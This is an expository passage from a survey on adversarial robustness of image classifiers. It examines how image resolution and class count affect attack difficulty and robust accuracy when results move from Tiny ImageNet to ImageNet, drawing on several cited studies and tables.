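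The attack budgets also differ from those for CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues use an L-infinity budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.005, or about 1.3/255, on Restricted ImageNet. Ilyas and colleagues use L2 budgets of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet. These are much closer in strength, at 2.3/255 and 2.0/255 per colour value if the change is spread evenly over the image and Restricted ImageNet images are the usual 224 by 224 pixels. High robust accuracy on Restricted ImageNet may therefore be partly due to large images, coarse classes, plentiful data or a weaker attack, and it is no evidence that a defence would work on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

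### Where the views part

Those who doubt that Tiny ImageNet results carry over to ImageNet expect larger images to give the attacker an advantage. Others blame scarce data for low robust accuracy, and expect resolution to matter less than the number of training images. They expect robust accuracy to rise when a dataset has fewer classes or more images per class, even if the images stay small.

If researchers use weak attacks, or report success rates without clean accuracy, the differences in results between datasets may partly reflect how they measured robustness.

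Even if nearly every objection above is right, defences could still rank in the same order on ImageNet. The best argument against expecting the same order is that a defence may rank first on Tiny ImageNet because it copes well with scarce data, an advantage that could disappear on ImageNet.

Detectors flag adversarial images instead of trying to classify them correctly. They may not follow the same pattern as defences, since Lorenz and colleagues found some attacks easier to detect in larger images.

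Pretraining on all of ImageNet is a useful test of the third view because it removes the shortage of photographs. If that shortage is the main problem, scores should rise sharply even at 64 pixels. Pretraining should help less if the main problem is lost detail, which enlarging the images can't restore.

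## Does higher resolution make attacks easier?

Whether higher resolution makes attacks easier depends on which perturbation budget stays fixed as the image grows. A fixed L-infinity budget allows a change of greater L2 length in a larger image, while the average change per pixel has to be smaller if the L2 budget is fixed.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, argue for comparing attacks across image sizes by how much they change each pixel value. Resizing a photograph leaves its average squared pixel value about the same, so its L2 length grows with the square root of the input dimension. If the attacker's L2 budget grows at the same rate, the ratio of picture to perturbation stays constant, and a person should find the change about equally visible, although this ratio ignores that the eye notices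 some patterns more than others. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues follow the same rule when they hold the mean squared error constant.

One useful baseline is a classifier that averages each 4 by 4 block of pixels in a 256 by 256 picture and passes the resulting 64 by 64 picture to a network trained at that size. If no value in the large picture changes by more than 8/255, no average does either, so the extra pixels don't help an L-infinity attacker. An L2 attacker needs a perturbation with four times the L2 length needed on the small picture, because the smallest change that shifts an average by a given amount shifts all 16 pixels by that amount.

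This shrink-first classifier has the same clean accuracy and per-value robustness as the 64-pixel network inside it, so larger images do not necessarily make a classifier easier to attack per value. If networks trained on larger images do become easier to attack, the cause must be how they use the extra detail.

### How gradients grow with image size

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues offer a reason why ordinary networks might do worse than the shrink-first classifier. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss $J$ with respect to the image. For a small change $\delta$, the loss rises by about

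$$J(x+\delta, y) - J(x,y) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \delta_i .$$

Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker does best with the FGSM step, $\delta_i = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, which makes all the terms add up:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \sum_i g_i \delta_i = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1 .$$

Random noise of the same size would raise some terms and lower others, so most of the effect would cancel. Under an L2 budget of $\varepsilon$, a step along the gradient raises the loss most, by $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_2$.

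The remaining step is to find how large $g$ is. Take a single output connected directly to $n$ input values. Before training, the weights are random with variance $1/n$, which keeps signals at about the same strength from one layer to the next. A typical weight has size $1/\sqrt{n}$. The gradient for each input is its weight, so the absolute gradients add up to about $n \times 1/\sqrt{n} = \sqrt{n}$. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier predicted growth in proportion to $n$ because they did not account for weights getting smaller as the number of inputs increases.

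The same rule holds for deep networks. The gradient for one input value is a sum over all the paths from that value to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights. A wider layer adds paths but has smaller weights, and the two effects cancel in the expected squared gradient, leaving only a factor of $1/n$ from the input layer, whatever the network's depth or width. The proof covers fully connected and convolutional networks with standard initial weights, but not the shortcuts between layers that ResNets use. Layers that average neighbouring values make the gradients smaller.

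By this argument, the rise in loss that an attack causes under a fixed L-infinity budget should double from 32 to 64 pixels and grow by a further factor of 3.5 from 64 to 224. Under a fixed L2 budget it should not change, because $\lVert g \rVert_2$ does not depend on $n$. The number of images whose predicted class changes also depends on how close each image was to a class boundary. The proof applies only before training, when the weights are random.

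### Tests after training

To test whether the pattern holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels by copying each pixel into a block. They trained separate networks at each size, with the same number of parameters, and spread the filters so that each covered the same part of the picture at every size. They then attacked the networks with PGD at about 0.2/255.

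Clean accuracy was the same at all four sizes, as expected, since the pictures had identical content. Both the L1 norm of the gradient and the networks' vulnerability grew with the square root of the input dimension, even after training. Adversarial training with PGD weakened this dependence, and strong enough training removed it, although clean accuracy began to fall at about that point. For a given clean accuracy, the adversarially trained networks were about equally vulnerable at every size, so in effect they had learned to behave like the shrink-first classifier.

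Copied pixels contain no new information, so the researchers repeated the test on images with real detail. They merged ImageNet classes into 12 groups, with about 80,000 images of 256 by 256 pixels, and shrank copies to the smaller sizes. Vulnerability depended on image size in much the same way. But this time, adversarial training gave better combinations of clean accuracy and robustness on the full-size images than on the shrunken ones. Real detail seems to help a network trained to use it robustly.

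On the enlarged CIFAR-10 training images, gradients fell during training and stopped depending on image size, even without adversarial training, but on test images they rose and still grew with the square root of the input dimension. The researchers suggest that on images it wasn't trained on, a network tends to return to the large gradients it had before training. If so, higher resolution should do more harm on a dataset with few images per class, such as Tiny ImageNet, than on one with many.

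The perturbations in these tests were about a fortieth of the usual 8/255. A linear approximation works best for changes that small, and the loss may curve considerably between there and 8/255, so the square-root rule is less reliable at the perturbation sizes most papers use.

### Why geometry does not settle it

In another body of theory, adversarial examples arise from the space that images occupy. Each 64 by 64 image is a point in a cube with 12,288 dimensions, one for each colour value in the image. If a region fills at least half of the cube, at most a fraction $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$ of the cube lies further than $\varepsilon$ from the region in L2 distance. This bound is about 4% at a distance of 1 and less than four in a million at a distance of 2.

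This effect, called concentration of measure, is surprising because the limit stays the same as the number of dimensions grows, while the cube's diagonal gets longer. The diagonal of the Tiny ImageNet cube is 111 long. A distance of 2, spread evenly over all the values in an image, changes each value by 9.2/255 on CIFAR, 4.6/255 on Tiny ImageNet and 1.3/255 on ImageNet.

Shafahi and colleagues applied this to classifiers in 2019, in a theorem that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate. Suppose the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to class $i$. For an image of that class, every point outside the region is an error, and those points fill more than half of the cube. Almost everything inside the region is therefore close to an error. For a random image of class $i$, the probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that an adversarial example exists within $\varepsilon$,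 is at least

$$1 - U_i \, \frac{e^{-\pi \varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon} .$$

Here $U_i$ is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube, on a scale where images spread evenly over the cube would have a density of 1. If $U_i$ stays below some fixed limit as images get larger, the probability approaches 1 for any given mean squared error.

Real photographs do not meet that condition. Nearly every point in the cube looks like coloured static, and the images of one class are concentrated in a tiny part of it, where their density is extremely high. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the size of that part by fitting a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which they vary most. They write the box's volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$. For Food-30, a set of food photographs, $\lambda$ averaged 1.53 at 64 pixels, so the box fills about $10^{-8165}$ of the cube.

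With a density that high, the theorem gives a probability above zero only if the mean squared error exceeds about $\lambda/\pi$, or 0.49. That is a change of about 178/255 to a typical value, which would wipe out the picture. The theorem, though true, therefore sets no useful limit on real images. Higher resolution makes this worse, since $\lambda$ rose from 0.82 at 32 pixels to 2.27 at 96.

The volume estimate is rough. Fitting a box in 12,288 dimensions requires more than 12,288 images, and Food-30 has 500 per class, so the researchers made 60 altered copies of each with flips, rotations, crops and compression. Copies of a few hundred photographs probably span a smaller volume than the whole class does. But even if $\lambda$ were a thousand times smaller, the theorem would not cover changes as small as those real attacks need.

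Crowding does not prove that a robust classifier exists, either. The paper also discusses a result by Pal and colleagues, which shows that robustness requires some crowding but is guaranteed only if the classes are also far enough apart. Nobody knows how to check that separation for real photographs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had already objected that images do not fill the space the way such theorems assume, and concluded that researchers should look for the fault in the classifiers.

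### The same photographs at four sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran the largest controlled test of resolution, training 192 networks on three datasets at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed. ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated pictures, and the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one.

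The researchers tested MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and CLIP, a large pretrained image encoder to which they added a small classifier. They tested each network without a defence, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input, and with a denoising step. They used the PGD attack with a budget too large to limit it, and stopped as soon as the network made a mistake, which gives an estimate of the smallest change that causes one. For each network, the paper reports the mean squared error (MSE) within which the attack succeeds on 90% of images.

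The table shows that figure for the most robust network at each size. It also gives the typical change per value (the square root of the MSE, in steps out of 255) and the L2 length, both calculated from the reported MSE.

| Dataset | Measure | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30 | MSE, millionths | 315 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.6 |
| | Change per value | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| | L2 length | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
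| VegSeed | MSE, millionths | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 |
| | Change per value | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| | L2 length | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| ResynthDB | MSE, millionths | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.48 | 3.28 |
| | Change per value | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| | L2 length | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Attacks became easier with each increase in resolution on all three datasets when measured by the change per value, but by L2 length they were harder at 400 pixels than at 64, though only slightly on ResynthDB. On Food-30, the change per value fell from 4.5/255 to 1.9/255 while the L2 length rose from 2.0 to 5.2. An attacker with an L2 budget of 3 would break at least 90% of the Food-30 images at 64 pixels, but fewer at 400. On these datasets, the statement that "adversarial examples become easier to construct as input dimension rises" would therefore mislead a reader who assumes a fixed L2 budget.

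The step from 64 to 256 pixels is the closest to the step from Tiny ImageNet to ImageNet. Over that step, the change per value fell by a factor of 1.9 on Food-30, 3.0 on VegSeed and 3.3 on ResynthDB. The square-root rule for untrained networks predicts a factor of 4, and the shrink-first classifier would show no fall. These networks therefore lose robustness per value at the higher resolution, but less than the rule predicts.

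The table shows only the best network at each size, so some much steeper falls don't appear in it. An adversarially trained MobileNet was the most robust network on ResynthDB at 64 pixels, but at 400 pixels its MSE was lower by a factor of about 340. Its L2 length also fell, from 0.9 to 0.3, so attacks on this network became easier by both measures. Identifying an image generator probably depends on faint, fine-grained traces that shrinking removes, and a network that relies on such traces is easy to mislead. The researchers also suggest that the effect is stronger where the task depends on weak cues. Tiny ImageNet's classes are objects and animals, so Food-30 is probably a better guide to Tiny ImageNet than ResynthDB is.

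CLIP allows a partial check on the cause because it resizes every picture to 224 by 224 before processing it, so its main network and that network's input size were the same at every resolution. Without a defence, the change needed to fool it on Food-30 still fell from about 0.5/255 at 64 pixels to 0.3/255 at 256. The attacker must have gained from controlling more values or from the sharper pictures, not from a network built for larger inputs.

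Adversarial training affected robustness more than resolution did. On Food-30 at 400 pixels, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 withstood a change per value about 5.7 times as large as the undefended one did. Raising the resolution from 64 to 400 pixels reduced the change per value that the trained network could withstand by a factor of 2.4, but it was still more robust per value at 400 pixels than the undefended network was at 64.

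Adversarial training gave the most robust network in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and image size. This is some evidence that the better of two defences on small images is also better on large ones. The best architecture varied more with image size. On VegSeed it changed from EfficientNet at 64 pixels to ResNet-50 at the larger sizes, and on ResynthDB it changed twice. A comparison of architectures at 64 pixels is therefore weaker evidence about ImageNet than a comparison of training methods.

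These results may not generalize to other training setups and datasets. The adversarial training had no fixed budget and used examples that had only just crossed a class boundary, unlike the usual training at 8/255. The training sets were also small, with about 240 images per class for VegSeed and 400 for Food-30. If scarce data makes the effect of resolution worse, as the gradients on test images suggest, the effect may be smaller on ImageNet.

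### Choosing the wrong answer

A targeted attack has to reach one particular class, and that class may occupy a small part of the image space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues to this case. If every class has at least a share $V_0$ of the cube, the extra L2 distance that the proof needs is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}} .$$

For 30 classes of equal size this is 1.04. It does not grow with the number of pixels, but L2 length does, so its share of that length shrinks towards zero. However, the proof requires the same limit on density as the original, and real photographs violate that limit here too.

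In the experiments, targeted attacks also needed less change per pixel value as the images grew. On Food-30, averaged over the target classes, they required 3.56 times the MSE of untargeted attacks at 64 pixels and 2.63 times at 400, which corresponds to perturbations 1.9 and 1.6 times as long. For the hardest target class, the MSE ratio fell from 5.46 to 4.41. VegSeed showed a similar decline. On ResynthDB, the average ratio fell from 3.46 to 2.27 at 128 pixels, then rose to 3.90 at 400. The researchers attribute the rise to numerical noise in very small changes.

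The falling ratio on Food-30 fits the theorem's prediction, but the distances do not fit its explanation well. The extra L2 length for a targeted attack grew with the image, from about 1.7 at 64 pixels to 3.2 at 400, and was well above 1.04 at both sizes. The paper leaves open whether the effect of resolution comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the networks. The shrink-first classifier shows that geometry is not the whole explanation for the loss of robustness per value, but it does not show whether a network could use the extra detail to become more accurate without that loss.

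### Studies without a steady trend

Two earlier studies resized standard datasets and got less regular results. Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, trained undefended networks on images at half, normal and double size and attacked them at L-infinity budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. On handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, the networks trained on the smallest images were almost always the most robust. On CIFAR-100, networks trained at the normal 32 pixels were more robust than those trained at 16 or 64.

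They suggest that at 16 pixels the network had too little detail to learn 100 similar classes from 500 images each, and that at 64 pixels the attacker had more pixel values to change. The enlarged images contained no extra detail to offset that advantage, so this does not test what would happen with real 64-pixel photographs.

Pan and Zufelt's ImageNet test, at 56, 112 and 224 pixels, covers almost exactly the range in question, but it can't show a trend because accuracy under attack was between 0 and 3.1% at every size. They rightly draw no conclusion from it. The Food-30 results suggest that the attack was too strong to reveal differences between sizes. On that dataset, an undefended ResNet-50 at 64 pixels already failed on 90% of images at a typical change of about 0.9/255. If ImageNet networks are similar, even a budget of 2/255 is far more than the attacker needs at any size. Searching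 for the smallest successful change avoids this problem.

Pan and Zufelt also tried two defences that smooth the picture before classification, JPEG compression and total variance minimisation. With these defences, larger images usually did better at small budgets, but their accuracy fell faster as the budget grew. On ImageNet, the 224-pixel images did very poorly at 8/255 and 16/255 with JPEG compression, but remained the most robust at every budget with total variance minimisation. Compression removes a larger share of the useful detail from a small picture. On 14-pixel digits, total variance minimisation did more damage than the attack at budgets up to 8/255.

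In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) resized handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and CIFAR-10 images to a range of sizes. They measured robustness only on images that the network had classified correctly before the attack. Robustness generally declined as images grew, but it was also poor at the smallest sizes under most attacks, though not under the Carlini-Wagner attack. They think that networks overfit when images are very small, and clean accuracy also dropped at those sizes.

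Both studies therefore find a size below which shrinking images lowers robust accuracy, at least under most attacks. That size probably depends on the task, since a digit is still readable at 14 pixels, while a Labrador is hard to tell from a golden retriever at 64. If 64 pixels is too few for Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes, some extra resolution could raise robust accuracy, even though it would give an attacker more pixel values to change.

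### Robust ImageNet networks at other sizes

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) provide some evidence of this on full ImageNet in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. They adversarially trained networks at 224 pixels with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, then tested them on images of other sizes without retraining. They expected two opposing effects, because larger test images often raise clean accuracy but also strengthen an attacker with a fixed L-infinity budget. All eight networks had their highest robust accuracy at 256 or 288 pixels, 0.2 to 2.2 points above their robust accuracy at 224 pixels.

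The table gives the results for a large convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B with a modified first layer, under AutoAttack.

| Budget | 192 | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| 2/255 | 64.6% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 68.6% | 68.4% |
| 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

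Much of the improvement comes from higher clean accuracy. At 4/255, the attack success rate calculated from these figures is 26.1% at 224 pixels and 25.5% at 256. If it had stayed at 26.1%, the higher clean accuracy alone would have raised robust accuracy by about 0.7 of the 1.2 points. The attacker's advantage is clearer at 8/255, where the success rate rises from 59.9% at 224 pixels to 63.9% at 320, and robust accuracy falls by 2.5 points even though clean accuracy is higher.

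Singh and colleagues also looked at L2 attacks. When they raised the L2 budget in proportion to image width, which keeps the change per value constant, larger images brought only marginal gains.

These tests cover a narrow range, since a 320-pixel image has only 2.8 times as many values as a 192-pixel one, while ImageNet images have about 12 times as many as Tiny ImageNet's. They also use one network at several sizes, so they don't show what training at each size would do. But they conflict less than they first seem to with the results of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. Although the networks for larger images in that study lost accuracy sooner as the changes grew, they too usually had higher clean accuracy and could keep more correct answers under very small changes. The study's 90% threshold is an attack success rate, so it doesn't reflect this advantage.

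Higher resolution can therefore raise robust accuracy at a small L-infinity budget and lower it at a large one. None of these studies trained robust networks on the same ImageNet classes at both 64 and 224 pixels, so the budget at which the higher resolution starts to lower robust accuracy is unknown for those classes.

The smaller budget usually used for ImageNet also offsets some of the effect of resolution. Singh and colleagues describe 4/255 as the standard L-infinity budget for ImageNet, which is half of the 8/255 common on CIFAR-10. On Food-30, the change per value that an attacker needed also roughly halved between 64 and 256 pixels. In terms of resolution alone, a Tiny ImageNet result at 8/255 may therefore be closer in difficulty to an ImageNet result at 4/255 than to one at 8/255. On VegSeed and ResynthDB, the needed change fell to a third or less, so the larger images would still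 have been easier to attack with half the budget.

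## Do more classes make a classifier easier to attack?

An untargeted attack can succeed with any of 9 wrong labels on CIFAR-10, 199 on Tiny ImageNet and 999 on ImageNet. A robust classifier has to score the true class above every wrong one for every perturbation the attack allows. This could make robust accuracy lower on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and lower still on ImageNet, even if all the images were the same size.

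### The smallest of many margins

Write $f_y(x)$ for the network's score for the true class and $f_j(x)$ for its score for another class $j$. The margin against class $j$ is the difference between the two scores. Dividing the margin by the fastest rate at which a change to the image can close it gives the approximate L2 distance $d_j$ to the boundary with class $j$. An untargeted attacker needs to cover only the shortest of these distances:

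$$d_j \approx \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{\lVert \nabla f_y(x) - \nabla f_j(x) \rVert_2}, \qquad d = \min_{j \neq y} d_j .$$

Adding a class can lower $d$ but never raise it, as long as the other distances stay the same. To see how large the effect could be, suppose that each wrong class has a 1% chance of lying within the attacker's budget, independently of the others. With $N$ classes, an image resists attack with probability $0.99^{N-1}$, which is 91% for 10 classes, 14% for 200 and 0.004% for 1,000.

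Real classes are not independent, so the true effect of adding classes should be much smaller. A picture of a Labrador is close to "golden retriever" and far from "school bus", and most of the 199 wrong labels are never the nearest one. An extra class helps the attacker only on images for which it is closer than every existing wrong class. Adding a class also changes the distances to the existing classes, because researchers train a new network for each set of classes.

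Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, prove a limit that applies to every classifier, however it was trained. They assume that images come from a smooth generator, a function that turns a list of random normal values into a picture and changes the picture only slightly when those values change slightly. Suppose $N$ equally common classes divide up the pictures. It follows from their theorem that, for at least half of the pictures, a change to the random values of length

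$$t = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{2N}\right) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

or less is enough to reach another class. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a standard normal value falls with probability $p$. The limit $t$ is 0.67 for 2 classes, 0.36 for 10, 0.23 for 200 and 0.20 for 1,000. Going from 10 classes to 200 therefore lowers the best achievable median distance by about 36%, and going from 200 to 1,000 lowers it by another 13%.

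The theorem limits how robust even the best possible classifier can be, and real networks may be far less robust than that. Fawzi and colleagues also note that earlier bounds implied the opposite, that attacks become less likely to succeed as the number of classes grows. Experiments are a better guide to how real networks behave.

### Small datasets with some classes removed

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, trained nine classifiers on handwritten digits from MNIST. The first separated only 0 from 1, and each later one added a digit, up to all ten. They chose MNIST because a network can reach similar clean accuracy on all of these tasks, which is rarely possible on other datasets. They ran two versions of the experiment, one with every available image of the chosen digits and one with a training set fixed at 10,000 images, divided evenly, so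 that the number of images per digit fell from 5,000 to 1,000 as digits were added.

In both versions, robustness fell as the number of digits rose. The researchers used only single-step FGSM because a strong attack could have broken all nine networks and hidden the differences between them.

Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on MNIST, photographed house numbers and CIFAR-10, using ordinary training and four attacks, including PGD and Carlini-Wagner. They scored robustness as in their resizing experiment, on correctly classified images only. Robustness again declined as they added classes, though they acknowledge that the trend was noisy.

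Both studies added the classes in a fixed order, and the later tasks contain harder pairs as well as more classes. This may explain part of the decline. The digits 0 and 1 look very different, while 4 and 9 can look alike, and only the ten-digit task includes both 4 and 9. Similarly, on CIFAR-10, "dog" is added two classes after "cat".

### The same images with merged labels

In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020), Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues avoided this problem by merging classes instead of removing them. They picked one CIFAR-10 class, such as "airplane", and trained nine networks on the full dataset. The first network had two labels, "airplane" and "other". The second had "airplane", "cat" and "other", and so on until every class had its own label. They repeated this with 20 random orderings of the classes. All the networks were ResNet-18s, adversarially trained with ten-step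 PGD and an L2 budget of 0.5.

Every network then had to classify each picture as airplane or not airplane. An attack succeeded only if it changed that classification. Changing a prediction from cat to dog did not count, even for the network that had separate labels for them, so extra labels gave the attacker no extra targets.

Robust accuracy still fell as labels were added. Cutting the labels from 10 to 6 helped little, but cutting them to 4 or 2 clearly helped. The extra labels must have affected what the network learned. A network that also has to distinguish cats from dogs during adversarial training seems to distinguish airplanes from everything else less robustly. Under the usual scoring, where any wrong label counts, the attacker's extra targets would add to this effect.

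When Qian and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary training, clean accuracy on the airplane question rose slightly with the number of labels, so lower clean accuracy does not explain the result. Finer labels give a network more information, which helps on clean images but evidently not on adversarial ones.

They also tried to turn the finding into a defence by training ten two-label networks, one per class, and choosing the class whose network gave the highest score. Against 20-step PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5, this raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 61.5% to 63.5%. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to 44.4%. A smaller network gained 8 points in the L2 test. These figures come from the strongest of three attacks designed for the combined model, but a better attack might shrink the gains.

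The defence uses ten times as many networks for a modest gain of one or two points, and on Tiny ImageNet it would need 200 networks. A version that needs less compute, in which one network picks a broad group and another picks a class within it, had poor robustness.

### ImageNet with 100 to 1,000 classes

The experiments above used at most ten classes. In *Scaling in Depth*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) tested larger numbers of classes, including 200, the number in Tiny ImageNet. They shuffled ImageNet's 1,000 classes, took the first 100, the first 200 and so on, and trained the same type of network on each subset at 224 by 224 pixels.

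Their method produces a proof of robustness from the network's Lipschitz constants. For each pair of classes, the constant $L_{yj}$ limits how fast the margin can shrink as the image moves in L2 distance. A correct prediction counts as certified if every margin is too large for the budget to close:

$$f_y(x) - f_j(x) \ge \varepsilon L_{yj} \quad \text{for every } j \neq y .$$

With 200 classes the network has to meet this condition 199 times for each image, and failing once is enough to lose the certificate.

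The table shows results for an L2 budget of 1, which changes each colour value by about 0.7/255 if spread evenly. The fourth column, calculated from the two before it, is the share of correct predictions that the method could certify. The last column comes from a second random ordering of the classes, which the researchers ran only up to 500 classes.

| Classes | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Share of correct predictions certified | Certified accuracy, second ordering |
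|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.5% | 37.4% | 74% | 34.3% |
| 200 | 40.2% | 27.5% | 68% | 26.5% |
| 300 | 34.6% | 23.1% | 67% | 22.7% |
| 400 | 31.0% | 20.4% | 66% | 20.3% |
| 500 | 28.9% | 18.9% | 65% | 18.8% |
| 700 | 26.3% | 16.6% | 63% | – |
| 1,000 | 23.0% | 14.2% | 62% | – |

When the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,000, an ordinary network of the same design lost only about 10 points of accuracy. The certifiably trained networks lost 27.5 points of clean accuracy and 23.2 points of certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues give the loss for these networks as 30 points, which is rounded up.

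Certified accuracy falls fastest at the start. It is already down 9.9 points at 200 classes, more than two-fifths of the total loss. The researchers found that accuracy falls roughly as a power of the number of classes, $A \propto N^{-k}$, with a much larger $k$ for certifiable training than for ordinary training. For certified accuracy, the first and last entries in the table give a $k$ of about 0.42, so each doubling of the number of classes reduces certified accuracy to about three-quarters of its previous value.

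This experiment gives a rough idea of how much class count could matter when comparing datasets. The hypothetical defence from earlier had 25% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 18% on Tiny ImageNet. If doubling the classes from 100 to 200 had the same proportional effect as in the experiment, it would reduce 25% to between 18% and 19%. Class count would then account for almost all of the drop, leaving little to attribute to the larger images. Going from Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes to ImageNet's 1,000 would roughly halve the score. These estimates assume that class count affects adversarial training as it does certifiable training, and Hu and colleagues do not know whether their pattern holds for other datasets and networks.

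### Three other explanations

Low clean accuracy is the most serious confound. The 100-class network could certify 74% of the images it classified correctly. At the same rate, the 1,000-class network would have certified 17.0% of all images instead of 14.2%. About 20 of the 23 percentage points lost in certified accuracy therefore came from images that the larger network got wrong without any attack. Correct answers became only moderately harder to certify as classes were added.

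Ordinary training lost far less accuracy than robust training on the same 1,000 classes, so the task's greater difficulty doesn't fully explain the drop. Requiring a wide margin against every other class seems to reduce clean accuracy more when there are more classes. The number of classes therefore affects robust training mostly by making the network worse at its basic task, and an attack success rate would not measure most of that loss.

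Another possibility is that robustness falls because each class has fewer training images. The table below shows how the data changed in each experiment.

| Experiment | Number of labels | Training images in total | Training images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, all images | 2 to 10 | rises | about constant |
| Li and colleagues, fixed total | 2 to 10 | constant | falls |
| Sun and colleagues | up to 10 | rises | about constant |
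| Qian and colleagues | 2 to 10 | constant | constant for each original class |
| Hu and colleagues | 100 to 1,000 | rises | probably about constant |

Hu and colleagues selected whole classes and do not mention discarding any images, so each class probably kept its usual number of images. Robustness fell as the number of classes rose in all five experiments, including those where the data per class did not shrink. Scarce data can reduce robustness further on Tiny ImageNet, but the effect of adding classes does not depend on it.

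Sun and colleagues found that when they gave ordinary networks more training images for the same classes, robustness at first declined and improved only once the training set was very large. The total number of images also rose in their class experiment, so some of the decline there could come from the larger training set. This problem doesn't affect Qian and colleagues' result, because all their networks saw the same images.

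Network size may also matter. Hu and colleagues used the same size of network for every subset, and a larger one might do better with 1,000 classes. On Tiny ImageNet, though, making their network eight times as wide raised certified accuracy by only 1.9 points.

The remaining explanation is that a larger set of classes contains finer distinctions. ImageNet has 118 dog classes, so a random subset of 100 classes will include about 12 of them and a subset of 200 about 24. As the set grows, a typical dog class will have a closer match among the other classes. None of the experiments fully separates this effect from that of the number of classes, but comparing the two orderings gives a hint of its size. With 100 classes, swapping one random set for another changed certified accuracy by 3.1 points, about a third of the loss from doubling the number of classes.

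Li and colleagues tested the effect of similarity between classes by keeping the number of classes at 11, with 1,000 training images each. One set of classes consisted of the same photographs in 11 editing styles, another of 11 ordinary ImageNet classes, and the third of random noise in 11 bands of brightness. The styles were the easiest to attack and the brightness bands the hardest. Robustness fell when the bands overlapped. Noise patterns are very unlike photographs, but the comparison between styles and ordinary classes is informative because clean accuracy was similar on both. Class count alone is therefore an incomplete measure of how hard a dataset is to defend.

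### When the wrong answer is another dog

Robust accuracy counts all errors equally. An attack that changes the prediction from Labrador to golden retriever is as much a success as one that changes it to school bus, though most people would consider only the second a serious failure. Two defences with the same robust accuracy can therefore differ greatly in practice if one confuses dog breeds under attack and the other confuses dogs with vehicles.

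For this reason, some researchers working on ImageNet used targeted attacks with a randomly chosen target class. The attacker must then cross one particular boundary regardless of the number of classes, and that boundary is usually not the nearest one.

Targeted scoring, by contrast, can make a classifier look safer than it is. Suppose an attacker can turn a Labrador picture into a golden retriever but into none of the other 198 wrong classes on Tiny ImageNet. An untargeted attack always succeeds on that picture, but a targeted attack with a random target succeeds on average once in 199 tries, which makes the picture look almost safe. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that the extra change a targeted attack needs, compared with an untargeted one, varies with resolution. A targeted result on ImageNet should not be compared with an untargeted one on Tiny ImageNet.

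Evaluators could merge similar classes, as Restricted ImageNet does, but that changes the task the network learns. They could instead keep all 200 labels during training and count an attack as successful only if it moves the image into a different broad group. Hu and colleagues mention another option, checking whether the right label stays among the network's top few answers under attack. They discuss this for photographs with several objects, where requiring one robust label forces the network either to ignore the other objects or to give up the guarantee. Both the broad-group and top-few scores would be useful on Tiny ImageNet because it includes similar breeds and pictures of two objects.

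### Black-box attacks on three datasets

A study of attacks that only query the network found mixed results. In *From Attack to Defense*, Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024) ran three of these black-box attacks against 12 types of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using 1,000 images from each dataset that all the networks classified correctly. They measured the noise an attack needed as one minus the structural similarity, a score of how alike the original and altered images look.

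The SimBA attack needed more noise on the two CIFAR datasets than on ImageNet. Juraev and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes, since SimBA pushes an image into a neighbouring class and a small push is enough when 1,000 classes are packed closely together. But the other two attacks, HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack, needed less noise on CIFAR, which the researchers attribute to image size.

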